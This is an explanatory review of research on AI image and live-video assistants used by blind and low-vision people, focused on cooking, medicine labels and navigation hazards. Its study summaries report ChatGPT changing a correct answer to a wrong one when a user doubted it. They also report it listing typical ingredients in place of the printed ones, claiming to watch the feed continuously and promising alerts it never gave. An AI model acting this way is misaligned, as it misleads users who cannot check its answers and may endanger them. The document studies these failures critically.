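The team told participants to use the app as much as they felt comfortable, but not to "take any critical decisions based solely on the information provided by the AI". This sensible precaution limits what the study can show about safety. Some people may have avoided risky questions, or asked them only when a friend was around. It is also easier to trust an answer when little depends on it. The study doesn't show how often people who haven't been warned act on an answer that wrongly describes something as safe.

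The participants had all used Be My AI or Seeing AI before. If beginners take worse photographs and know less about the usual errors, they would probably fare worse. The app sent daily reminders, and about 6% of entries, after adjusting for how much each person used it, were attempts to find out what it could do. The study ran through the American holiday season, when some people were travelling.

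Six of the 20 participants asked half of the questions, so they had a large influence on the accuracy figures. The one who asked the most, an artist, often wanted to know how his clay sculptures looked to sighted people. The overall accuracy of 57% could easily have been higher or lower with a different mix of people, so the breakdown by type of question is more informative.

A more serious gap for safety is that the correctness figures leave out the 77 questions the researchers judged unanswerable, because they didn't grade the replies to those. When a question can't be answered from the picture, a model ought to abstain, and a made-up answer is most likely to mislead.

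If GPT-4o abstained on all 77 unanswerable questions, then 122 of its 626 replies (19%) contained false information. If it made something up every time, the total would be 199 (32%). In the test by Huh and colleagues, the older GPT-4V failed to abstain on between 18% and 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. If GPT-4o failed at those rates, 22 to 25% of all replies in the diary study would have been false or unsupported. That is only slightly more than 19%, but the difference matters to the user because any definite answer to an unanswerable question is a guess.

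GPT-4o is also more than two years old. Today's models would very probably read packets better, and might give far fewer wrong cooking times in answer to the same questions. The remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to notice, and people would get less practice at noticing them.

### Long answers to short questions

Even an accurate assistant can be hard to use if it buries the answer in a description of the worktop. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what blind people do about this. Mirchandani's report on Be My AI's lengthy replies drew on this University of Maryland study.

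Eleven blind people, four with no sight, first visited a laboratory, where they learned some ways to steer a chatbot. They then used Be My AI for ten days at home and elsewhere, and discussed the results in an interview. The team collected 418 conversations, 363 of them from those ten days. Participants used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app.

People typically entered about 10 words per conversation and received about 160 in reply. Hearing 160 words takes about a minute at an ordinary speaking pace, although many people set their screen readers to go much faster. A minute is too long to listen when a pan may be burning, though it is acceptable for a description of the view from an aeroplane window.

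The app's design caused part of the problem. Be My AI described each new photograph before the user could ask anything, so the description couldn't be tailored to what the user wanted to know. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One was looking for her television remote and wanted the app to tell her only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could quickly take another. Instead she had to sort through a description of everything else in the picture.

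Participants reported that most conversations met their goal. The researchers roughly grouped the 363 conversations into 286 short successes (79%), 53 fairly short failures (15%) and 24 long exchanges of 8 to 21 rounds with mixed results. A conversation counted as a success if the user felt they had got what they needed, so a believable wrong answer would count. This may be one reason the 79% figure is so much higher than the 57% of answers that graders marked correct in the GPT-4o study.

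### What prompting fixed

The table shows the main ways participants tried to improve the replies. They had learned some of these methods in the laboratory and worked out others themselves.

| What the user did | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for less | "Less details,.. just tell me what is very close to me" | Shorter answers with less irrelevant detail |
| Stated the purpose | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | Advice that fitted the goal, sometimes across several photographs |
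| Split the question up | Which shelf is the box on, and how far along? | Fuller answers, but slow |
| Described the object | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Helped to tell similar things apart, if the user knew what they looked like |
| Mentioned being blind | Asked what was around an object, not where it was in the frame | More usable directions |
| Challenged the answer | "Does the price actually say $69.99?" | A corrected answer, perhaps only because the user had suggested it |

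These methods mostly dealt with length and relevance, and people didn't use them consistently. On average, about three-quarters of each participant's everyday conversations included a plain question. One woman who had used Be My AI for months was pleased to learn in the laboratory that she could ask for less detail, but she never did so during the ten days. She said she just asks for information when she wants it. Be My AI also didn't keep preferences after a conversation ended, which made stating them less worthwhile.

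The study can't show how much prompting improved accuracy, because the researchers didn't compare the same questions with and without it. People used the most prompting techniques in the long, difficult conversations, so a simple comparison of success rates would probably make prompting look less effective than it is.

Shorter answers carry their own risk, because extra detail sometimes helps a listener notice a mistake. Several participants wanted only a yes or no to simple questions, such as whether a bag contained broccoli, which seems fine in that case. But if a cook asks about the sausages and the reply mentions carrots, the cook can tell that the camera is pointing at the wrong pan. A cook who has asked to hear only about the sausages may miss that clue, along with any warning that colour is a poor guide to safety.

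### What prompting did not fix

In about 16% of the everyday conversations, the first picture or pictures didn't contain the information needed to answer the user's question, and no wording could make up for that. Another photograph solved the problem in roughly two-thirds of these cases, which suggests that being able to add pictures matters more than clever phrasing. In the rest, about 5% of all conversations, the question remained unanswerable.

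Getting a better photograph was often difficult. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked Be My AI how to improve the picture, without success. The app tended to give general advice, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, when the problem was that the label was out of frame. Google's Guided Vision, which appeared later, is meant to solve this problem.

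Prompting also didn't reliably expose factual errors. When one participant asked for the date on a bag of salad, the assistant answered February 2024. She knew the salad couldn't be that old, but she would have had no reason to question an error of a few days. Participants did accept some wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where the answers were hard to check.

The corrected price in the table shows why challenging an answer is a weak way to check it. Be My AI first gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, then changed it to $69.99, the correct price, when the user suggested that figure. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new answer came from the picture or from the user's suggestion.

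Software could do some of this checking. UMIACS, the University of Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies, describes a prototype called VerifAI that checks answers in the background and can prompt the user for a clearer photograph when an answer might be inaccurate. A new photograph could expose errors caused by blur or bad framing. Students built the prototype in summer 2025 under Zamiri Zeraati's supervision.

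### Sausages, dough and meat

The Maryland study has several cooking examples. One man photographed sausages and later described the reply he would have liked: "Maybe it still looks pretty pink—stir a little more, maybe about five minutes." The researchers don't give the reply he received. They note that current vision-language models are poor at estimating how much time has passed or remains.

His ideal answer would be good advice for sausages that are plainly raw, but it relies on colour to show when they are done. Meat can lose its pinkness before it reaches a safe temperature, so a reply that matched what he wanted could still lead him to eat undercooked meat. The five minutes would also be a guess unless the assistant knew how thick the sausages were and how hot the pan was.

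Another participant, who wanted to know whether her dough was ready, asked several smaller questions about how it looked rather than asking for a verdict. She called breaking up a question like this "the only way" to be sure that a response was completely correct. That is too strong, because flaws in a photograph affect every answer about it. But descriptive questions do suit the model better. In the GPT-4o study, the model was right most often about visible features. A baker can also combine a description of the surface with how the dough feels.

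The same participant often photographed meat and asked about its colour, marbling and how evenly the marinade covered it. These questions suit a camera and are not about whether the meat is safe, so an accurate answer can be useful without encouraging anyone to skip the thermometer.

Participants' trust in the app depended on what they thought was at stake. Two said they would ask a sighted person about medicines, though one of them was happy to rely on the app to identify food and clothing. Another participant assumed that the app would report only what was printed on a package. The wrong doses and cooking times in the GPT-4o study contradict that assumption.

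Mistaking broccoli for beans is low-stakes, but misjudging whether chicken is cooked or misreading the temperature on the packet is riskier. People who would never rely on an app for a pill might ask it these questions without hesitation because they treat all questions about food as low-stakes.

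## Observed use of live video, from kitchen objects to moving hazards

With live video, a user can turn a packet or move the phone while talking, instead of taking another photograph and waiting. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched six blind people and two people with low vision use Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. Two researchers stayed with each person, helped when ChatGPT couldn't, and stepped in when something looked unsafe.

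Four of the nine tasks involved objects: a souvenir cup, two spice bottles, four spray bottles, and a selection of juice cartons and chocolate bars. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, for stairs or a lift, and for a sheltered bench outdoors, and asked about a building's interior and a taxi pick-up point. None of the tasks involved cooking. The researchers didn't expect everyone to finish every task and they report no success rates, so the study describes the assistant's failures but doesn't measure how often they happened.

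ChatGPT did best with objects that were still and in full view. A man with low vision held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and it correctly read out 70%, 55% and 65%. When glare hid the label on another man's chocolate bar, ChatGPT asked him to angle it. He didn't know how, so it told him to tilt the bar away from the light, and then read the label. People in the survey of product photography had wanted this kind of advice. The same advice might also help ChatGPT read the shiny display of a kitchen thermometer.

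### Typical ingredients in place of the printed ones

One woman held up the two spice bottles, oregano and a chilli-lime seasoning, and asked about the ingredients, which weren't shown on the sides facing the camera. ChatGPT replied that oregano is just dried leaves and that a chilli-lime blend "usually has" chilli pepper, salt and citric acid, and sometimes sugar or garlic.

She then asked for the ingredients on the bottles. ChatGPT again listed what such a blend "typically includes", but this time it left out garlic and added lime oil. It also said she could check the label for details. When she asked it to check the label for her, it agreed, gave almost the same list and asked whether she could read the label.

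The picture didn't show the answer, so it would have been more useful to ask her to turn the bottle round. Instead, the assistant answered from patterns it had learned from text. Her only clues were words like "usually" and "should", which are easy to miss in a fluent spoken reply. Another participant asked about the calories in the juice cartons and was told that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving. The three cartons in that task had 100, 100 and 35.

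A list of typical ingredients is least reliable for the products that could harm someone with an allergy. If 5% of chilli-lime seasonings contained milk powder, an assistant that always listed the usual ingredients would be right about milk for 95% of them but would miss it in all of the other 5%.

The equivalent at the stove is a reply such as "chicken breast usually takes six minutes a side". That may be a fair generalisation, but a cook who has just pointed the camera at the pan could easily mistake it for a judgement about their own chicken, which would need longer if it were thick or half-frozen.

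This doesn't seem to be limited to ChatGPT. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sighted by Default*, interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people. All seven who had used AI apps complained of unreliable answers. One said that the AI used the internet to fill in what it couldn't see clearly, without telling her.

### How a doubtful question changed a correct answer

Another woman in the ChatGPT study was holding two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly identified both as ruby grapefruit. She asked, "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?" ChatGPT replied that if the label said so, that was the scent. She asked what the label said, and it answered that the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". It repeated this when she asked again. When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologised for misspeaking.

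None of the four bottles in the task was peppermint citrus, so the new answer was wrong, unlike the corrected dog-bed price in the Maryland study. The picture therefore can't explain the change, and Chang and colleagues reasonably call it sycophancy.

Her next question, about what the label said, was neutral, but the answer was still wrong. The false scent was already part of the conversation, so the model could build on it. One leading question can therefore probably cause wrong answers to the neutral questions that follow it.

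An assistant that gives way when questioned is more dangerous when the user hopes to hear that food is safe. Suppose it correctly reports that a biscuit contains almonds, and a hungry person asks, "Are you sure it isn't the plain one?" If the assistant gives way, its answer will be falsely reassuring. The same could happen if it reports that a sausage looks raw in the middle and the cook asks, "Are you sure it's not done?" Questioning a reassurance, as in "Are you sure it's not still raw?", would at worst produce a false alarm, but hungry people are more likely to question a warning.

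### Asking blind people to look

ChatGPT asked other participants questions similar to the one about reading the spice label, such as whether they noticed any signs, landmarks or doors. It told one woman to check a sign or ask someone nearby. Six of the eight participants found such replies confusing or frustrating.

Several people told ChatGPT that they were blind, but this mostly made little difference. When one man asked for help describing a cup in non-visual language for a blind person who had never seen, ChatGPT asked him what colour the cup was.

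Telling a blind person with an allergy to check the label is less dangerous than inventing an ingredient list, because it at least suggests that the assistant hasn't read the label. But the person still doesn't know whether the food is safe. For undercooked food, the equivalent advice would probably be "make sure there's no pink left". A blind cook can't check that, and colour is a poor guide to safety even for a sighted cook. A reply that mentioned a talking thermometer would be better for both.

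Zhao and colleagues use the term "sighted-default bias" for answers that assume the user can see. They argue that this bias also explains long descriptions, which a sighted person can skim, and overconfident ones, which a sighted person can check. This is plausible, but their interviews can't establish what causes the models' behaviour.

The problem also appears when blind people photograph instructions. In *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), blind participants tried to assemble, operate and repair household products with help from AI tools and manuals. None completed the tasks independently, and they got fewer than half of the steps right. In one example, Be My AI described a part only as similar to another part, which doesn't help someone who can't see either drawing. The tasks needed precise handling as well as good instructions, so the AI tools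 may not have caused every failed step.

### Promised alerts that never came

One man told ChatGPT he was going to rotate a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but he heard nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round.

Another participant told ChatGPT he suspected it wasn't watching continuously. It replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and describe things as he moved, without specific questions. He asked it to go ahead. It described some wall panels, a screen and a table. When it then stayed silent as he panned the camera around the room, he said, "See? It's lying to me."

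All eight participants tried and failed to get a running description. One asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before ChatGPT located it.

The turn-taking design caused this. ChatGPT replied when the user finished speaking, and a change in the picture did not trigger a new reply. The model still said "I'll let you know" because that is the natural answer to such a request.

A smoke alarm is useful because nobody has to ask it whether there is smoke. An assistant that waits for questions can report only the hazards that the user already thinks to ask about, and only at the moment of asking. A simple calculation shows how little protection regular questions give to someone walking. Let $w$ be the number of seconds between a hazard coming into view and the person reaching it, $d$ the delay before the person hears the answer, and $T$ the time between questions. If $w$ is no longer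 than $T$, the chance of hearing about the hazard in time is at best:

$$P = \frac{w-d}{T}$$

Someone walking at one metre a second reaches an obstacle three metres away in three seconds. If they ask "Is anything in my way?" every ten seconds and hear each answer one second later, the chance of asking and hearing the answer within those three seconds is (3 − 1)/10, or 20%, even if every answer is correct. If answers take three seconds or more, the chance is zero.

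Silence is also ambiguous. A cook who asks an assistant to speak up if the oil starts smoking may take silence to mean the oil is fine, when the assistant has stopped describing the picture. This is as dangerous as wrongly telling the cook that the oil is safe, and it gives the cook no statement to question.

An assistant that talks all the time wouldn't solve this, because it would drown out the sizzle of the pan or the sound of traffic. In the interviews by Zhao and colleagues, 14 of the 15 participants wanted audio that didn't block their hearing. The assistant therefore has to stay quiet until there is something to warn about. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026), a test of unprompted assistance, includes rules for when an assistant guiding a blind user should speak. It should speak if there is an obstacle within three metres, a change in the ground such as stairs or a kerb, or an approaching vehicle,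 and stay silent if the path is flat and clear for at least five metres.

### Delays and missing frames

Ten of those 15 interviewees said that delays could lead to failure or injury when surroundings are changing, and one wanted warnings of obstacles to be accurate to half a second. When Liu and colleagues timed models for VIABench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames of video, and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. A person walking at one metre a second would cover almost 5 metres while waiting for the first model and over 15 while waiting for the second. These were open models running on a single graphics processor, and commercial services may well be quicker.

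An assistant can also miss something because it never receives a picture of it. Google's Live API lets developers build live video into their own apps. According to Google's Firebase documentation, it takes one frame per second, which is unsuitable for fast-changing video. The Gemini app may work differently.

At one frame a second, something that stays in view for 0.4 seconds, such as a cyclist crossing a gap between parked vans, has a 60% chance of falling between frames. A cyclist who stays in view and is travelling at five metres a second moves five metres between frames. Sausages brown much more slowly, so that rate should be enough to follow them, although a sudden flare-up could happen between frames. By default, a Live API session with video lasts only about two minutes, which is less time than sausages take to cook, but developers can extend it.

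### Wrong directions in an encouraging voice

All the participants in the ChatGPT study had trouble with the directions ChatGPT gave, which were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door and, when questioned, said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also lost track of where people had been. One woman had already turned to face the right way when it told her to turn around and go back.

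Meanwhile it kept encouraging them with phrases like "You're doing great! Keep going", even when it had sent them the wrong way. One participant worried that someone might hear this when about to step off an edge. Praise that is the same whether the user is right or wrong doesn't help them judge safety, but it can make them less cautious. For a cook pouring boiling water beside a mug instead of into it, no feedback would be better than praise.

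Some descriptions did help people find their way. A woman with usable vision in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors of a building. She followed ChatGPT's instruction to head for the bright area, listened for people coming in, and reached the entrance. In corridors, people with canes asked about signs and lifts, and seldom about obstacles the cane could find.

Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies of navigation and related technology in *From White Canes to Edge AI*. They point out that a cane immediately signals an obstacle or a drop by touch and leaves the user's hearing free. However, it can't read signs, and it misses hazards at head height, such as low branches or barriers. Electronic aids could fill these gaps, but the researchers note that few have been tested with blind people and that constant audio warnings can make navigation worse.

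### Obstacles, stairs and street crossings

The best recent numbers on moving hazards come from VIABench, which includes a separate test of unprompted warnings. For each event in a video, annotators marked the period in which a warning would be useful. A model scored 0 if it gave no warning during that period. Otherwise, GPT-5 scored the warning from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the annotators' description. The table gives average scores out of 100.

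| What the model should warn about or point out | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Stairs up or down | 26.2 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| Pedestrian crossings | 6.0 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 11.7 |
| Pedestrian traffic lights | 8.7 | 28.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Road surface | 42.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| The user veering off course | 16.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
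| Average for all 21 types of event | 21.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 |

GPT-5 scored 62.9 for answering questions, almost three times its average for warnings. Answering questions well is therefore weak evidence that a model can warn users.

GPT-5's score of 18.9 also depends on how well it described the obstacles, so it may have noticed more than 18.9% of them. The commercial models also had to judge from single frames, which puts them at a disadvantage with anything that moves. The scores for crossings are particularly uncertain, because the published detection rates imply that the test included only about 41 crossings. Kimi-VL, a small open model, scored 41.7 on crossings, well ahead of GPT-5.

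Timing was a large part of the difficulty. InternVL3.5-8B responded at a useful moment for 37% of obstacles. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues chose when it should respond, and its score for obstacles rose from 13.5 to 40.8. With the timing set for it, the model could often describe a hazard adequately.

LiveCC, a model designed for continuous video, spoke during about 76% of the periods when a warning was due, but only because it talked almost constantly, and its average score was still only 3.1. The scores don't directly penalise false alarms, so they don't show how often the other models would have interrupted someone on a clear pavement.

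Most of this footage shows people walking, so it doesn't measure whether a model would detect a pan catching fire. However, the models had trouble speaking at the right time, which a kitchen alarm would also need to do. Their scores don't justify relying on them to cross a road.

### Newer products and the missing retest

No one appears to have repeated the nine ChatGPT tasks with a product from 2026, and the newer evidence is piecemeal. In VIABench, GPT-5 answered well about the staircase and the washing machine. This is encouraging on sycophancy and invented details, but these are only two examples, and neither user pushed the model to change a correct answer.

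In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at the same time (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*). According to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026), it replaces the turn-based system in ChatGPT Voice. This should make interruptions easier. But listening while talking is different from watching a camera and deciding to speak, and no published test appears to show whether GPT-Live reports what the camera shows after saying it will.

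Google's Gemini Live had a similar limitation in 2025. In a forum discussion, *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* (2025), a user with a Pixel 9 Pro reported that it described the scene only when prompted, although another user had heard otherwise. Google has since added Guided Vision, which gives real-time descriptions. In a demonstration described by Android Authority, it guides a user to the oregano on a spice rack. This is close to what the 2025 participants needed when the label was on the wrong side of the bottle, but a company demonstration doesn't show how often the feature works.

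Google warns users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation, safe movement or detecting obstacles, and not to use it in place of a cane, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026).

A live assistant designed specifically for blind users may help, although the evidence comes from the designers' own test. Zhao and colleagues built VIA-Agent, which gives short answers, keeps track of the user's goal and rates its own confidence. Nine blind and low-vision people tried using it to find objects and get around. They succeeded about as often as with Doubao, a Chinese assistant with live video, but took an average of 92 seconds instead of 117 and needed fewer exchanges.

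VIA-Agent is instructed to discard low-confidence information. That is sensible when it would otherwise be guessing the flavour of a soup. But when it detects a possible step down or a possible patch of raw chicken, leaving that out could be more dangerous than mentioning it.

Google's *Running Guide agent* describes a prototype for blind and low-vision runners that handles urgent warnings differently. A phone worn on the chest runs two systems. A fast model that separates the path from its surroundings issues "STOP" alerts and steering sounds, while a slower vision-language model examines selected frames and describes the scene. The stop signal therefore doesn't have to wait for the slower model to compose a sentence. Google is also trying the system on smart glasses, which give a wider and steadier view. The company gives no figures for missed obstacles or false alarms, and no one appears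 to have published an independent test of smart glasses as a hazard alarm for blind people in 2026.

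## Surveys and interviews: reported harm and how users catch errors

About one in five blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe pictures say that its mistakes have harmed them. The figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,735 Americans with and without disabilities, which the American Foundation for the Blind ran and introduced in *The AI Quagmire* (2026). Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) published the results on picture descriptions in *Innovation for Access* that August, based on the answers of 622 people who used them.

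Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision. In this group, 51% used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. AI was used to read text by 93% of the group, and 76% used it for details such as what is in a can. Sixty-one of the 290 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%).

One person asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The error was obvious, and the user decided to confirm such information with a human from then on. Another used AI to help with tax forms and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a person. Both users caught the error before acting on it, so the 61 cases seem to include near misses as well as injuries. Hanuschock and Silverman don't report how many of each there were.

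### What the 21% measures

The 21% is the share of people who reported ever being hurt, not the risk of asking one question. If each question carries the same small chance $r$ of harm, the share of people hurt at least once after $n$ questions is:

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If everyone had asked one question a day for a year, a 21% share would mean that about one question in 1,500 caused harm. If they had asked one a week, the rate would be about one in 220. The survey didn't record how many questions people asked, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

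This also complicates the comparison with sighted users, 73% of whom used AI descriptions less than once a week. If they asked one question a month for a year, the 9% who reported harm would mean about one harmful answer in 130, a higher rate than for blind people who asked every day. These frequencies are invented, but blind users might report more harm partly because they ask far more questions. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest it may also be because blind users can't check a description by looking, and because some ask about riskier things, such as medicines. All three explanations are plausible, and the survey can't separate them.

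The survey also misses errors that nobody noticed. If an assistant misread an ointment label as "apply four times a day" instead of "twice a day", the instruction would sound reasonable, and the user couldn't check it by chewing, as they might with food. Someone who fell ill after an assistant wrongly called a sausage cooked would answer "no" to the survey question if they blamed a different meal.

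About 68% of disabled users, most of them blind or low-vision, rated the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. Disabled users may have had better tools or more practice, but they may also have given higher ratings because they noticed fewer errors. Unnoticed errors probably inflated the trust ratings in the diary study too.

### How people catch errors

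Interviews describe how people find errors, but can't show how common those errors are. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023. All of them used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so much of what they described concerns older software for recognising text and objects. For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind people in 2024 about newer tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini. *Beyond Visual Perception* describes the experiences of 14 Be My AI users.

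A check is more useful when it can't fail for the same reason as the assistant's answer. If the assistant misreads a blurred label, a second app using the same photograph may well misread it too, but the blur doesn't affect what the cook can feel by touch.

### Touch, sound and memory

In interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, an app identified one participant's packet as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". The participant felt the cellophane wrapping and knew that it was corn on the cob. Another participant shakes tins to tell them apart, because beans, sweetcorn and tomatoes sound different. A third rejected the colour an app gave for a shirt because the fabric felt like that of a different shirt.

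These checks are almost completely independent of the photograph. Smell is too, and it can reveal sour milk that looks normal. But each sense works for only some checks. Tins of peaches and pears feel the same, and neither smell nor touch reliably shows whether chicken is safe.

Memory can help users catch errors in familiar places. One participant used Be My AI in a bar they knew well and heard it list brands of tequila that the bar didn't sell. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, a woman heard a description of objects next to her dogs, but knew from the layout of her home that they weren't there. Memory is less useful for a new product or in someone else's kitchen. It can also lead users to doubt a correct description, so a surprising answer is worth checking but isn't necessarily wrong. A teacher doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never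 come across one in a staff room before, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

Sometimes people can check an answer by trying it out. The same teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number of their work phone, then called it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor. This check works very well because calling a wrong number exposes the error and does little harm. A sausage can't be checked safely this way, because the person would have to eat it.

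People can also use touch to test the assistant itself. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, describe a participant who heard one model call a medicine bottle square and another call it round. He said he could hold the bottle to find out which was right, and would then distrust the model that got it wrong. A mistake about the shape would be a useful warning, but a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model had also read the dose correctly, because small print is much harder to read than a bottle's shape is to recognise.

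### Taking another photograph

One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) usually takes three or four photographs from different angles and said, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." Taking more photographs can correct errors caused by blur, glare or bad framing, as the two pictures of the cough medicine showed. But the model's other weaknesses remain, and a sausage that has browned before it is safe to eat will look brown in every photograph.

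Another interviewee blamed bad answers on their own photography ("garbage in, garbage out"), which Sakib and colleagues call a self-blame bias. The interviewee was partly right, since GPT-4.1 made far more mistakes on flawed photographs of products than on clear ones. But someone who always blames the photograph may keep retaking it when the model is at fault, or trust the model too much once the picture is good.

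### Asking the assistant again

Tang's blind co-author used Be My AI to find out what was on a radiator's control panel. He switched the buttons on and off and reworded his questions to check whether its descriptions changed to match. This is better than repeating a question, because the correct answer should change when the panel does, but it still didn't tell him what the panel showed. He later checked with his partner and learned that Be My AI had kept describing things that weren't there, such as a green power button when the button was unlit.

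Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on cases where models agreed on a stable answer that was wrong because the video contradicted common expectations. For example, a model that associates power buttons with green may answer "green" every time, even when the button in the video is another colour.

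Rewording a question about the same picture can change the answer. Chen and colleagues report that asking Gemini whether some clothes matched produced the answer that they "don't really match", but asking whether they went well together produced the answer that they were "a fairly standard casual combination". A cook who asks "Is it cooked?" and then "Is it still raw?" might likewise get contradictory answers, and would then have good reason to distrust both. Compatible answers would be only slightly reassuring.

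Users can challenge an assistant's answer, but whether it then changes or keeps that answer is weak evidence of which answer is right. One of Sakib's interviewees likes to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and described a reply that changed the colour to maroon. ChatGPT also changed its answer about the grapefruit spray when challenged, but its first answer had been correct. Be My AI told one of Alharbi's participants that their white cane was a hiking pole, and kept that answer when they questioned it.

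Follow-up questions are more useful for finding what the first answer left out. *Beyond Visual Perception* reproduces a social media exchange about a photograph of three eggs in a frying pan. Be My AI described the whites and a broken yolk but didn't mention any eggshell. When asked directly about eggshell, it reported a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk. The cook could then check this answer independently by feeling for the shell with a spoon.

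### Using a second app

Checking with a second app can reveal an error without showing the correct answer. One of Alharbi's participants photographed a room with both TapTapSee and Seeing AI. One app described an object as a clock and the other described it as a hat, and the participant was left wondering whether it was either.

Chen and colleagues tested this approach more systematically with 15 blind people. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe nine difficult pictures three times, giving nine descriptions of each picture. Participants looked for unreliable claims in a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a summary of where they agreed and disagreed.

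| What participants received | Claims they flagged per picture | How reliable they rated the descriptions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| A summary of agreements and disagreements | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Most of the claims participants flagged were false, impossible to verify from the picture, or matters of opinion, so comparing descriptions did help them find errors. However, when they used the list, differences between descriptions prompted 97 of the 101 flags, so they would probably have missed an error that appeared in all nine descriptions. They also flagged some correct details that only a few descriptions mentioned.

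Different models share errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of vision-language models, counting a question as failed only if a model got it wrong three times. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair failed, both failed 32 to 37%. If the two models fail equally often, each fails about half of the questions that the other fails. When both failed, they made the same type of mistake 71 to 76% of the time.

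A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a second opinion. Suppose two apps are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and let $c$ be the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. Both are then wrong on a share $0.2c$ of the questions and both right on $0.6 + 0.2c$, so the share of their shared answers that are wrong is:

$$\frac{0.2c}{0.2c + (0.6 + 0.2c)}$$

| Chance that the second app is wrong when the first is | Shared answers that are wrong |
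|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 6% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 20% |

If apps make errors independently, agreement between them cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 6%. If their errors overlap to a realistic degree, the risk falls only to about 12.5%. If a brown but undercooked burger misleads every app, agreement doesn't reduce the risk at all.

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. That study used text tasks, so the pattern may differ for photographs.

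Two apps can also make the same error if they share an assumption. One of Alharbi's participants had work paperwork dated 10/01, meaning 10 January, which Seeing AI read out as 1 October. A second app that assumed the American order of month and day would give the same wrong date. The same could happen with a use-by date on imported food. Asking for the exact characters instead of the date would at least expose the ambiguity.

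A different kind of tool is a better check on an AI's answer than a similar app. One of Sakib's interviewees scans the barcode on a tin of beans first, then checks whether the AI also describes beans. A barcode scanner looks the product up in a database, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to read the label. But it can't detect spoiled food, and some products aren't in the database. One of Alharbi's participants spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a drink from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI didn't recognise it.

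### Asking another person

Many interviewees turn to a sighted person for anything important. Be My AI told one woman in *Beyond Visual Perception* that there was an object behind her. She searched and found nothing, then asked someone, who confirmed that nothing was there.

Human helpers can also guide a user through a task. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper about the same 14 users, describes a woman who called a volunteer about her thermostat. The volunteer read the setting as 69, asked what setting she wanted, and told her to keep turning until it reached 71. Another time, a helper told her to turn on the lights, whereas she expected that an AI would just have said "dark room".

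A helper in the kitchen can look at the food itself instead of a photograph, but may still make the same mistake as the assistant if they judge a sausage by its colour.

A helper who has already heard the AI's answer is a weaker check. One of Tang's interviewees recalled an online post about an AI that had described a picture as showing someone's hands on a braille book. An agent from Aira, the paid service, agreed. After the user shared the description with a group, the "book" turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons, small sweets stuck to paper in rows. The AI's description may have influenced the agent, or rows of dots may look like braille to anyone.

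*Beyond Visual Perception* proposes letting users forward an AI description to a human helper for fact-checking, since this should be quicker than describing the picture from scratch. It probably would be, but helpers might accept a plausible error they wouldn't have made themselves. A cook who asks "What do you see?" before mentioning the AI's answer gets a more independent opinion.

### Whether a doubtful answer is better than none

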